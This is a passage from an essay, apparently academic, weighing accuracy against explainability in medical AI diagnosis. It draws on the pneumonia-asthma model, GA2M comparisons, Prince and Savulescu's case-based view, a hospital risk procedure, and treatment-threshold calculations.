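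Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque tool ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer. Her doctor can describe the side effects and report that the tool is very accurate, but cannot say why this operation is more likely to go well than the alternatives. Holm thinks the tool's record is not enough to justify deferring to it here.

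Most people would probably agree, but the example is about treatment. The woman might choose to keep her breast despite a somewhat higher risk that the cancer returns, and she can only make that choice if somebody tells her how the risks compare. She has no such choice to make about the diagnosis. According to a passage that Holm quotes, patients should know how much confidence to place in a diagnosis and the rationale for a treatment. Validation can show how much confidence a diagnosis deserves, if the tool has been tested on similar patients.

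Holm says validated accuracy may sometimes be enough, and asks for more only where the principles of shared decision-making apply. This is a sizeable concession, because if a doctor can establish the diagnosis first and discuss treatment afterwards, Holm's requirement may not apply to the diagnosis at all. It still applies where the two are hard to separate, for instance when a patient must decide whether to have a risky biopsy because a tool has flagged possible cancer.

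Like Durán and Jongsma, Holm argues that a tool's output cannot settle what a doctor should do, because that depends partly on the patient's values. A full explanation of the output would not change this.

Another problem with the Explanation View is that it relies on post hoc explanations, which may misstate how the model works. Holm replies that a simplified account of a network might still help people understand it, just as the ideal gas law helps them understand real gases despite simplifying how they behave. The comparison is fair, but scientists trust the gas law because they have tested it thoroughly and know roughly where it becomes inaccurate. Holm accepts that developers still have to produce explanations that meet this standard. A doctor who adopted his view today would often not know whether the explanation on her screen was good enough to satisfy it.

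Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, thinks that rigorous validation can help provide the explainability patients and doctors need to act autonomously, but that it isn't enough alone. *Co Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision* relaxes the demand differently, holding that an explanation should be available to any patient who requests one but that doctors have no general duty to offer it. This would spare patients who don't want the details, but it wouldn't help a doctor with a black box much, because she can't know in advance which patients will ask.

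### Whether patients do better with a tool their doctors understand

London's case for accuracy is that it benefits patients. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) accept that goal but argue that a less accurate, interpretable tool may sometimes benefit patients more. A tool improves a patient's health only if somebody acts on its output, and doctors may act more readily on output they understand.

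Suppose again that a black box detects 90% of clots and a simple scoring table detects 85%. Imagine 1,000 patients whose clots their doctors would otherwise miss. If doctors act on 80% of the black box's correct flags and 90% of the table's, the results are:

- Black box: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 720 patients treated.
- Scoring table: 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 765 patients treated.

The table, though less accurate, would lead to treatment for 45 more patients. With these sensitivities, doctors would have to act on its correct flags only about 6% more often than on the other tool's for it to lead to more patients being treated. The figures are invented and leave out false alarms, but they show how a small difference in doctors' behaviour could cancel a small difference in accuracy.

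Hatherley and colleagues have some evidence that doctors might behave like this. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake and people who find it opaque. A radiologist who has watched an embolism tool flag lymph nodes fits all three groups.

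Accuracy also matters less to some doctors than London assumes. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. Knowing why the tool had picked out an area could matter more to the second group than a small gain in accuracy.

Hatherley and colleagues think designers have a reason to build interpretable tools if enough doctors prefer them, even if that preference is only a prejudice. They also think the preference may be justified, because greater diagnostic accuracy does not guarantee better health. They do not expect post hoc explanations to solve the problem. For example, highlighting the parts of a breast scan that led to a high-risk rating gives a doctor who disagrees with the rating little reason to change her mind. Hatherley later defended such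 explanations in his paper with Munch and Bjerring, but here he and his colleagues favour interpretable models.

The argument's weakness is that it describes only a possibility. Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which patients did better because their doctors had a less accurate but more interpretable tool. They point out that there is little evidence that even very accurate tools have improved patients' health, but this is not evidence for interpretable ones. Doctors who understand a tool might also accept more of its wrong answers, which experiments could test. If doctors ignore an accurate tool, their hospital could try training them before buying a less accurate one.

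London's rule permits a simpler model if someone has shown that it benefits patients, so he and Hatherley and colleagues disagree mainly about who must produce the evidence. When a condition is serious and tests have shown that the simpler model misses more cases, it seems reasonable to ask its supporters to show that doctors' behaviour makes up for the missed cases. They need much less evidence if the difference in accuracy is tiny or uncertain.

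### What doctors can learn from a tool's reasons

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, consider how an explanation could improve the doctor's own judgement. A doctor might plan one treatment while a transparent tool recommends another. If she saw that the tool gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, she might look into it and learn of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She would then change her mind for a reason she could state. In another case, she might find that the tool had given ethnicity too much weight, and overrule it.

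If the tool is a black box, the same doctor must either keep to her own plan, although she knows the tool is right more often than she is, or give up her judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think she may lose some integrity by deferring to the tool, because she acts against her own convictions for reasons she doesn't understand. Deferring also leaves her less able to account for what she did.

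Explanations may help even when the doctor and the tool agree. In another of the paper's examples, a nurse senses that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest but cannot say why. A transparent tool confirms this and identifies the breathing pattern responsible, which the nurse can then look for in later patients. Lim and colleagues also cite real research in which a model linked creatinine, a substance doctors measure in blood to check the kidneys, with how well certain cardiac-arrest patients did on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Researchers then developed a new score that included creatinine to help decide who should receive this treatment.

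One objection is that a tool's reasons may make no sense to a doctor. Lim and colleagues discuss an imaginary system that recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man named Hal, partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that badminton may stand for an active life, and that his doctor could use it to start a conversation about what he values. The conversation might well be useful, but the doctor would be guessing why badminton affected the recommendation. She would be filling a gap in the explanation with her own ideas, as a radiologist does when she decides what a coloured patch refers to.

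Another objection is that doctors need good reasons for a decision, whether or not the tool used them, so a second AI could supply the reasons afterwards. Lim and colleagues compare this to a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to defend all her decisions. Patients would learn little from his speeches, because he could defend the bad decisions just as well. Lim and colleagues accept that a system that refused to defend bad decisions would be valuable, but they ask why anyone who had built one and found it accurate would not use it to make the diagnosis.

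Lim and colleagues do not claim that transparency is necessary, or that it always outweighs accuracy. They count a post hoc explanation as transparent only if it closely matches how the model works, and they admit that this may be impossible for any black box worth using. They also expect explanations to be less valuable in emergencies, when doctors have no time to think them over. In one study of children in cardiac arrest, each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of surviving to leave hospital by 12%. On their account, the urgency of a condition reduces the value of an explanation, but its seriousness may increase it. A doctor who suspects Huntington's disease, for example, has weeks to question a tool's explanation and a great deal to gain by catching a mistake.

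### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

Reading a model can also reveal mistakes before a hospital uses it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a project from the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models they tried.

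The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without it, their risk would have been much higher. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients' death rate low.

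The researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma rule, because it was trained on the same data, but nobody had read the rule in the network itself. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. They worried that the network might also have learned similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The team chose logistic regression, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

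An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. The model's predictions for them would have looked correct until a hospital acted on them. The most important point in favour of inspection is that it can find a dangerous error that more testing of the same kind would miss.

London replies that the model was not biased if its purpose was to predict deaths under standard care. It correctly predicted that asthma patients who receive intensive treatment are less likely to die than some other patients. The mistake would be to use it to estimate patients' risk before treatment. The data could not support that task for any group, since everybody's outcome depended partly on the care they received. Correcting the number for asthma would leave the distortions for other patients in place. London thinks that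 with full records of each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

Caruana (2022) largely agrees about what the problem is. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* describes the original model as correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. This leaves the question of how people would notice that a model was unsuitable for the decision they had in mind.

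Later work suggests that careful thought about the data may not be enough. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the old datasets and found the asthma pattern again. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps because such patients had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and explains that the chest-pain and heart-disease patterns had been missed because the earlier program had learned no rules about them. The original team had found the asthma problem and worried about others like it, yet these patterns went unnoticed for about two decades.

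People inspecting a model might also miss a harmful pattern that seemed medically plausible. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what every doctor knows. And the case doesn't show that a doctor needs an explanation for each patient, since researchers found the problem before any hospital had used the model.

The example also applies only partly to diagnosis, because later treatment affects whether a patient dies but not whether a scan shows a clot. A diagnostic tool is therefore less likely to make this particular mistake, though it can learn to rely on other misleading cues, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray.

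### Whether a readable model has to be less accurate

Most of these arguments would be easier to accept if interpretable models were as accurate as black boxes. Hatherley and colleagues quote a 2016 statement by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that there is "an inherent tension" between a model's performance and its explainability. Rudin disagrees, because she thinks people who can understand a model's results can often improve how they process the data and so get a more accurate model. In a paper with Radin, she suggests that it may always be possible to build an interpretable model, and that researchers have not been trying. She would bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless somebody has shown that no interpretable model can match them.

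The pneumonia study offers a direct comparison on tabular data, meaning records with named features such as age and blood pressure. Caruana and Lou's newer model is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It calculates a risk score by adding separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can look at, and a term such as f(age, cancer) describes how two features act together. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. For example, a score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%. If a very high fever adds one point, the score becomes −1.2 and the risk about 23%. An expert who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero or redraw it without changing the other terms.

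Caruana and colleagues tested how well this model predicted death in 4,352 pneumonia patients and return to hospital within 30 days in 100,823 patients. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died (or returned) than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

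| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without interactions | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA2M ranked pneumonia patients slightly better than either black box in the table, and it predicted returns to hospital almost exactly as well as the better of the two. On the same pneumonia data, the neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so it was roughly level with the GA2M. These results support Rudin's view for this kind of data. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* makes the broader claim that models like the GA2M appear to be as accurate as neural networks on healthcare problems.

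But accuracy depends heavily on which interpretable model is chosen. On another pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77, so a hospital that insisted on logistic regression would have lost a lot of accuracy. Even small changes that make a model easier to read can reduce its accuracy. When Caruana and Lou's team replaced exact values such as age with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01.

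Even a readable model can also become harder to examine in full as it grows. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and a doctor could look through all of them in an afternoon. The hospital-return model has more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues show only the terms that matter most for a particular patient. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of many earlier inpatient stays, including 19 in the past year. This would help a doctor understand one prediction, but it would be less help to someone looking for another rule like the asthma one, which could be among thousands of terms that nobody has examined.

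The method's developers ran the 2015 comparison, and their table includes no modern deep network. Both tasks involve predicting what will happen to a patient, not diagnosing a disease. The result shows that a readable model can match strong black boxes on medical records, but not that one will do so for a given diagnosis.

This approach is harder to apply to images. A model that adds up contributions from named features needs each feature to mean something on its own, and a single pixel of a CT scan means almost nothing. Rudin and Radin cite several studies in which researchers made deep networks more interpretable by constraining them, without significantly reducing their accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues, who report this, give no figures. A loss that looks insignificant in a computer-vision study could still matter when diagnosing a serious disease. If an interpretable tool's sensitivity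 for clots were two percentage points lower, it would miss 20 more of every 1,000 clots.

Rudin's condition is therefore easier to apply to records than to scans. A hospital considering a black box for blood results can ask the manufacturer to train an interpretable model on the same data and report how both perform on the same patients. If the two are equally accurate, the arguments from care, shared decisions and inspection all favour the interpretable one, and London has no objection to it. For scans, there may be no interpretable tool of similar accuracy to buy. A hospital that insisted on one would have to rely on its radiologists alone, including for the clots they tend to miss.

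## The view that the answer depends on the case

If no interpretable tool reads scans well enough, a hospital has to choose between using a black box and having its radiologists read scans unaided. Prince and Savulescu think no general rule gives the right choice for every hospital and every patient. They oppose blanket bans on black boxes, but they also deny that a tool's accuracy is always enough to justify using it. They think medical decisions vary so much that no single moral theory should govern them all. Instead, they work through particular cases and revise their principles when these conflict with what seems reasonable in a case.

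### Why accuracy is necessary but not enough

On their account, a black box must diagnose at least as accurately as doctors do, or relieve symptoms at least as reliably. Even then, doctors usually need at least one further reason to use it, for example that the decision is urgent, that the patient has agreed to its use, or that she has no other access to care.

Prince and Savulescu give the example of a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box recommends a treatment that substantially reduced pain in 70% of patients in trials, but it cannot explain why the treatment works. Her doctor prefers a treatment that has a 50% chance of success but comes with an explanation. The first is the better choice on accuracy alone, but Prince and Savulescu think she could reasonably choose either. She may care most about relief from pain, or she may have gone so long without answers that an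 explanation would itself be a relief. They note that women with endometriosis, a common cause of pelvic pain, wait 6.6 years on average for a diagnosis, and that many feel doctors distrust what they say about their symptoms.

This is a good reason to offer her the choice, but it has little bearing on most serious diagnoses. Their other example, acne, doesn't threaten life either. They are describing patients who would give up a slight or moderate gain in accuracy to get an explanation. But an explanation is little comfort if the diagnosis is wrong, and the same gain in accuracy matters more when a missed diagnosis could kill.

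Prince and Savulescu also think a doctor can often supply the missing explanation. In another of their cases, a black box predicts that a middle-aged woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends that she start beta blockers, which slow the heart. Her doctor tells her the prediction makes sense because the patient has had neck and jaw pain, discomfort in her upper abdomen, swollen ankles and wheezing. Prince and Savulescu consider the decision justified because the doctor has checked it against medical knowledge and the patient can check it against her own values.

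The doctor doesn't know whether the tool used any of those symptoms. In a paper with Lim and Schaefer, Savulescu himself compared reasons supplied afterwards to the speeches of a hired rhetorician. The symptoms do show that heart disease is plausible, which is a useful check. But many people with the same symptoms will not have a heart attack within three months, so only the tool's record supports the figure of 70%, and an honest doctor would tell the patient so.

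### What seriousness and urgency change

Prince and Savulescu argue that errors do more harm when a condition is serious, so doctors need more accuracy. They think this may justify or even require using a black box when it is the more accurate tool, but that seriousness alone does not justify using one. For diagnosis, they compare an accurate black box to other reliable machines that detect what doctors cannot detect unaided.

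Treatment is different because, when a condition is serious, the choice of treatment has a large effect on the patient's life. The patient should know that a black box is involved, consent to its use and take part in choosing the treatment. For instance, someone just diagnosed with Huntington's disease may want to try the standard treatments first. Because the disease has no cure, he may later have good reason to try something a black box recommends, even if nobody can explain the recommendation.

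Urgency strengthens the case for a black box. In a life-threatening emergency, doctors can generally treat a patient without getting her consent or discussing the options with her, because the delay would harm her. Emergency doctors already act on incomplete information and often justify their decisions afterwards. Prince and Savulescu conclude that it would be inconsistent to keep a highly accurate tool out of the emergency room because its outputs cannot be explained. They think an accurate and reliable black box is generally justified for conditions that are both serious and urgent, such as pulmonary embolism.

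However, the emergency rules relax only what doctors must tell patients. A doctor who has no time to explain a clot still needs good evidence that there is one. Urgency also depends more on the patient than on the disease. Someone who has collapsed may need treatment within minutes, but the patient in the opening case came for a routine cancer scan and can probably wait for an angiogram. Prince and Savulescu propose a guideline that, even in an emergency, doctors should favour the black box only if it is faster and more reliable than the usual methods.

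### Decisions that depend on values

Even a tool that predicted perfectly who would live longest after a liver transplant would not settle who should get the liver, because hospitals also have to distribute organs fairly and people disagree about what fairness requires. A patient whom the tool ranked low would want to know why. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues argue in *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) that fair procedures for allocating medical resources demand explainability. Prince and Savulescu agree that accuracy may not be enough here, and want people to audit each allocation decision before a hospital acts on it. Diagnosis is different because whether a patient has a clot does not depend on what other patients deserve.

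Although emergency triage also involves deciding whom to help first, they are more willing to accept black boxes there, because speed itself saves lives and triage already aims to help as many people as possible. They are less sure about using black boxes in pandemics and natural disasters, which often hit disadvantaged people hardest but also make speed more valuable.

Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, distinguish facts from values in decisions about whether further treatment is futile. A doctor must estimate how likely the treatment is to help and decide what chance is too low to justify continuing. Better data can improve the estimate but cannot determine the threshold. Thresholds such as 1% or 0.1% are arbitrary, and a patient who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably want a treatment with a very small chance of success.

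Even errors in the estimate can be hard to notice. Prince and colleagues warn that if doctors withdraw treatment from patients they consider hopeless, those patients die, and their deaths make the prediction look correct. A tool trained on these patients' records could score well in tests while repeating the doctors' mistake.

### Conflicts with medical knowledge, and bias

Prince and Savulescu think doctors usually should not follow an AI tool's answer if it conflicts with known medical theory and has no other support. They allow a possible exception if the tool is highly accurate and a terminally ill patient with no alternative gives informed consent. This is close to Chan's exception for patients with little to lose. They also say nobody should criticise a doctor for relying on an accurate tool when she has no reason to disagree with it.

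The radiologist in the opening case fits neither description. A clot in that artery would not conflict with medical theory, but she has a reason to disagree with the tool, because she looked and did not see one. Prince and Savulescu do not say whether her reading or the tool's record should prevail. This is a large gap in their account, because doctors most need to know whether they may rely on the tool when they disagree with it as she does.

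Bias against a group can rule out a tool that looks accurate overall. Suppose doctors detect 83% of clots in both men and women, while a tool detects 95% in men and 75% in women. If equal numbers of men and women have clots, the tool detects 85% overall, so it seems better than the doctors. But it would miss 25 of every 100 clots in women, while the doctors would miss 17. The minimum standard of accuracy must therefore apply to each group separately. People can test for this bias without understanding the model by comparing its results across groups, but they have to think of the right groups.

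A hospital could use this tool only for men. Women would then be no worse off than before, but they would not benefit. Prince and Savulescu reject black boxes that are accurate only for a privileged group. But they acknowledge that other work, including a paper Savulescu co-wrote, defends using a treatment or tool only for the people it helps.

They are more flexible about patients in remote areas who have no doctor nearby. They worry that very high standards of accuracy could leave these patients with no care, and they would accept a tool that is "sufficiently accurate". This seems to conflict with their own minimum, unless they mean to compare the tool with the care a patient would otherwise receive. That comparison is better because a tool that misses more cancers than a city specialist could still save lives where patients would otherwise get no diagnosis, provided they can ask a doctor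 to review the result.

### The opposite conclusion about seriousness

Other writers conclude that more serious consequences call for more explanation. *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, contrasts software that recommends songs with software that recommends a critical medical treatment. It advises developers to make systems easy to audit, particularly in critical contexts, and to make individual decisions traceable to their inputs as far as possible. The group published its final guidelines in April 2019, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to Beltramin, Lamas and Bousquet (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the Utilization of Black Boxes for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, the group concluded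 that the explanation required depends heavily on how a wrong output would affect the patient.

The draft guidelines give little help when explanation and accuracy conflict. According to the draft, there is "no set way" to settle trade-offs between its principles, and it gives no guidance on how many missed diagnoses a hospital should accept to get a tool that people can understand. The World Health Organization is clearer about this. Beltramin and colleagues report that it wants people to understand AI decisions as far as possible, but does not want explanation to take precedence over evaluating how well a system performs.

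Philosophers disagree too about whether medical AI must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) reviewed 44 papers and found that 17 made explainability a general requirement and 27 did not. Ten of the 27 held that the need for explainability depends on the context. Some papers argued that decisions need more explanation when they are riskier or involve more value judgements. Others argued that a large benefit can outweigh the lack of an explanation if there is no other way to get that benefit. Some called for information about the training data in almost every case, and for further explanation only as the risk and the degree of automation increased.

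Grammenos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management*, cite a systematic review for the view that opacity is acceptable in low-risk screening but high-risk interventions need an interpretable justification. Interventions differ from screening in the kind of decision as well as the level of risk. Prince and Savulescu also ask for more patient involvement when the decision is about treatment. A clearer test would compare two diagnoses, for example whether diagnosing a potentially fatal clot needs more explanation than diagnosing a mild rash.

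### Where the two conclusions part

Both sides agree that errors do more harm when the condition is serious. Suppose 1,000 patients have a clot, and doctors who use a black box miss 100 of them. An explainable tool alone misses 120, but its explanations help doctors find 30 of those, so they miss only 90. The explainable tool is better, and its advantage grows as the clots become more dangerous. If its explanations helped doctors find only 10 of the 120, they would miss 110. The black box would then be better, and its advantage would also grow as the clots became more dangerous.

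In this example, the seriousness of the disease makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which tool is better. The two sides disagree mainly about the factual question of whether explanations help doctors catch enough errors to make up for any loss of accuracy. If they do, even someone who cares only about saving lives should want explanations for serious diagnoses. Otherwise, more patients die when explanations are required, and the number of additional deaths rises with the deadliness of the disease.

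Explanations may matter for reasons other than catching errors. Prince and Savulescu mention that patients may need more trust when the risks are greater, and that serious harm creates a greater need to explain what went wrong. If a patient dies of a missed clot, her family has a stronger claim to an explanation than someone who used the wrong skin cream for a week. Explanations matter more in serious cases, but so does preventing deaths, and it is hard to defend accepting many more deaths to explain each one better. If two tools would lead to nearly the same number of deaths, the family's claim is a good reason to prefer the explainable one.

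The two sides disagree less about supervision. Prince and Savulescu want meaningful human oversight of all AI-assisted medical decisions, and more of it when a decision is complex or ethically sensitive. But a supervisor needs a way to tell when the tool is wrong. Looking longer at the same scan won't give the radiologist one, but an angiogram will give her new evidence. A serious condition can therefore justify an extra test even if nobody can explain the first result.

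### Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu's procedure

Savulescu has also helped to turn this approach into a procedure for hospitals. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, judge AI systems by the risks of using them, and do not require them to be interpretable. The procedure has five steps:

1. Check that there is a reasonable scientific case for using the system for its intended purpose.
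2. Look for practical, ethical and legal problems that could arise in use, and try to fix them.
3. Estimate the harms and benefits, assign the system to a risk class, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
4. Apply the safeguards for that class.
5. Check that the system is worth its cost and whether patients must consent to it.

The safeguards become stricter as the risk increases:

| Risk class | Research ethics approval | Human oversight | Further evidence |
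|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (standard use) | Not needed | Minimal, with regular monitoring | Surveillance after introduction |
| Moderate (innovative use) | Needed | People check the system's outputs | A comparison with existing care, such as a randomised trial |
| High (experimental use) | Needed | People check the system's outputs | Early studies of safety and usefulness in patients, before any larger comparison |

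Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the classes. Standard use adds no risk beyond what current practice accepts, while innovative and experimental uses depart from it moderately or significantly. Their main example, which they class as moderate-risk, is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would seek patients' consent to surgery. At first, staff would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review the patient's consent. Later, people might review only the difficult cases.

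The hospital should consider using the system if the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, and reject it if the risks are greater. If the balance is unclear, the hospital should consult a wide range of experts, including people from other countries and with different values. It may go ahead if reasonable experts still disagree, but not if they agree that the system is a bad idea.

### An embolism tool in the procedure

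Suppose a hospital applied these steps to the Dublin embolism tool. For the first step, the published results easily provide a scientific case. In the second, the hospital would consider the known causes of the tool's false alarms and questions about scanners, staff training and regulatory approval. In the third, the main benefit is finding clots that radiologists would have missed. The harms include unnecessary blood thinners and clots missed because a radiologist felt reassured when the tool raised no flag. The hospital would also have to allow for uncertainty about whether treating small clots helps.

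Allen and colleagues classify AI for diagnostic images as minimal risk. They mention misdiagnosis and excessive reliance on the software, but recommend only regular monitoring and audits. That seems reasonable if the tool only prompts radiologists to look again. It is much less reasonable if doctors start blood thinners because of a flag they cannot confirm. Treating patients on that basis would be a large departure from normal practice, so it should count as at least innovative, and probably as experimental until somebody has studied how often such flags are right.

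The same software can therefore belong to two risk classes, depending on how doctors use it. A hospital that approved it to prompt doctors would not have approved it as a reason to overrule a radiologist. The seriousness of the disease does not determine the class either. Allen and colleagues put liver allocation in the moderate-risk class, despite its life-or-death consequences, and embryo selection for fertility treatment in the high-risk class.

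The last step doesn't fully cover diagnostic tools. Allen and colleagues say that a hospital should offer patients a choice about a system they interact with directly, but may introduce a purely administrative one without their consent. A patient never interacts with the embolism tool, yet it may determine whether she takes a drug that could make her bleed. Her doctor can ask her to consent to the drug, but the procedure doesn't specify whether the doctor should also tell her that the diagnosis came from software.

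### How the formula treats uncertainty

For the third step, Allen and colleagues multiply three quantities:

Risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

Expected benefit = probability of benefit × size of benefit × uncertainty

They define uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, where confidence lies between 0 and 1. If a hospital's confidence in its estimate of a harm halves, the calculated risk doubles. This treats harms cautiously, but read literally, the formula also doubles the expected benefit when confidence in the benefit halves.

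Suppose a tool has a 1% chance of a benefit worth 40 points and a 5% chance of a harm worth 10 points. With full confidence in both estimates, the expected benefit is 0.4 and the risk is 0.5, so the hospital should reject the tool. If the evidence for the benefit turns out to be weak and confidence in it drops to 0.5, the expected benefit rises to 0.8. The hospital should then consider the tool because it knows less about whether the tool works. If confidence in both estimates drops to 0.5, the figures become 0.8 and 1.0, so the added uncertainty doesn't change the comparison.

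Allen and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they ask for more caution when benefits are uncertain. Multiplying the benefit by confidence, instead of dividing by it, would fix the example by lowering the expected benefit to 0.2. But this could be too cautious, because uncertainty would then both increase the risk and reduce the benefit. A promising tool might fail the test even where existing care was very poor. A simpler method would be to use the best estimate of each probability, then repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible figures. If the answer changes, the hospital needs a better study before it can rely on the result.

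### Whether weighing each case guides a doctor

*Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a review of the field, reports a common complaint that ethical principles for AI are often too abstract and broad to settle practical problems. Prince and Savulescu give more specific answers for some cases. They would reject a tool that is less accurate than the available doctors, support using an accurate one in a serious emergency, and oppose letting a black box allocate livers unchecked.

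Their advice is less clear for cases in between. One of their guidelines is to favour accuracy when a tool is significantly more accurate than current practice and the main aim is to improve patients' health. Another is to favour explainability when a decision needs the patient's input, even if that means a minor loss of accuracy. Both could apply to a cancer diagnosis that will lead to a choice between operations. A doctor could treat the diagnosis and the choice of operation as separate decisions, but she would still have to decide how large a loss of accuracy counts as minor.

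It is also unclear how the other considerations combine. The article says that an accurate tool probably needs at least one other factor in its favour. In a summary published in January 2026, Prince and Savulescu say that a black box is permissible if it is highly accurate and reliable and meets other conditions, such as patient consent and regulatory oversight. Urgency might be enough to justify using an accurate tool on an unconscious patient under the article's version. The lack of consent might rule this out under the summary's version, although their discussion of emergencies suggests that they would allow it.

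The procedure for hospitals is more definite, but it mostly covers whether to introduce a tool and how to supervise it. A hospital could follow every step and still leave the radiologist unsure what to do about one disputed flag. To compare treating now with waiting, she needs to know how often such flags are right, how dangerous the clot would be if left untreated, how likely the drugs are to cause serious bleeding, and how long an angiogram would take. Without those figures, two careful doctors could consider everything on the list and reach opposite decisions about the same patient.

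## How accurate a tool must be when the condition is serious

In the 1970s two American doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, worked out how to combine such figures into a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating a patient is better than waiting. Their rule implies that a doctor can be right to treat a patient for a serious disease that the patient probably doesn't have.

### The treatment threshold

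Suppose a doctor must decide now and has no further test to order. Let p be the probability that her patient has the disease. B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, meaning how much better off that person is with treatment than without. H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have it. Treatment brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

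p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

Some invented figures for a lung clot show how low the threshold for treatment can be. Suppose that an untreated clot kills or disables 25% of patients, that blood thinners prevent 80% of those outcomes, and that the drugs cause an equally bad bleed in 2% of patients, with or without a clot. Treating 100 patients who have a clot prevents 20 deaths or disabilities and causes 2 bleeds, a net benefit of 18. Treating 100 patients without a clot causes 2 bleeds and has no benefit. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 18), or a 10% chance of a clot. A doctor should treat patients who have a 12% chance, even though about seven of them will take the drugs needlessly for every one who needs them.

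How certain doctors must be before they treat a patient depends on the treatment as much as on the disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts two deadly diseases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion, because the drugs are so toxic.

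A mild disease can have the same treatment threshold as a deadly one. *How do physicians decide to treat* explains the model using the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. If antibiotics helped an infected patient nine times as much as they harmed an uninfected one, the threshold would be 10%, the same as for the clot, even though a wrong decision about the clot would do far more damage.

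On these figures, blood thinners would be better than doing nothing if more than one in ten disputed flags were right. But the radiologist can also order an angiogram. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who has another test available. The doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and let the test result decide in between.

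Suppose an angiogram detects 90% of clots, clears 95% of patients who have none, and does no harm itself. With the same benefit and harm as before, the doctor should order it if the probability of a clot is between about 0.6% and 51%. If waiting for the scan would make a patient with a clot lose a third of the benefit of treatment, the upper threshold falls to about 21%. A radiologist who thought a disputed flag had a 30% chance of being right should therefore order the scan for a stable patient but start treatment at once for one who was getting worse, because the second case is more urgent, even though the clot is equally serious in both. In practice she might also start the drugs and stop them if the scan was clear, an option this simple calculation leaves out.

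Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) report in *The threshold model revisited* that the model has not spread widely in clinical practice because its thresholds seem implausibly different from the ones doctors use. They think this is partly because people apply the formula to the wrong question. For example, to decide whether a patient who has already had a clot needs drugs to prevent another, a doctor needs to know the risk of a bad outcome without treatment, not the probability of a disease. The doctor should treat if that risk is greater than the harm of the drug divided by the share of bad outcomes it prevents.

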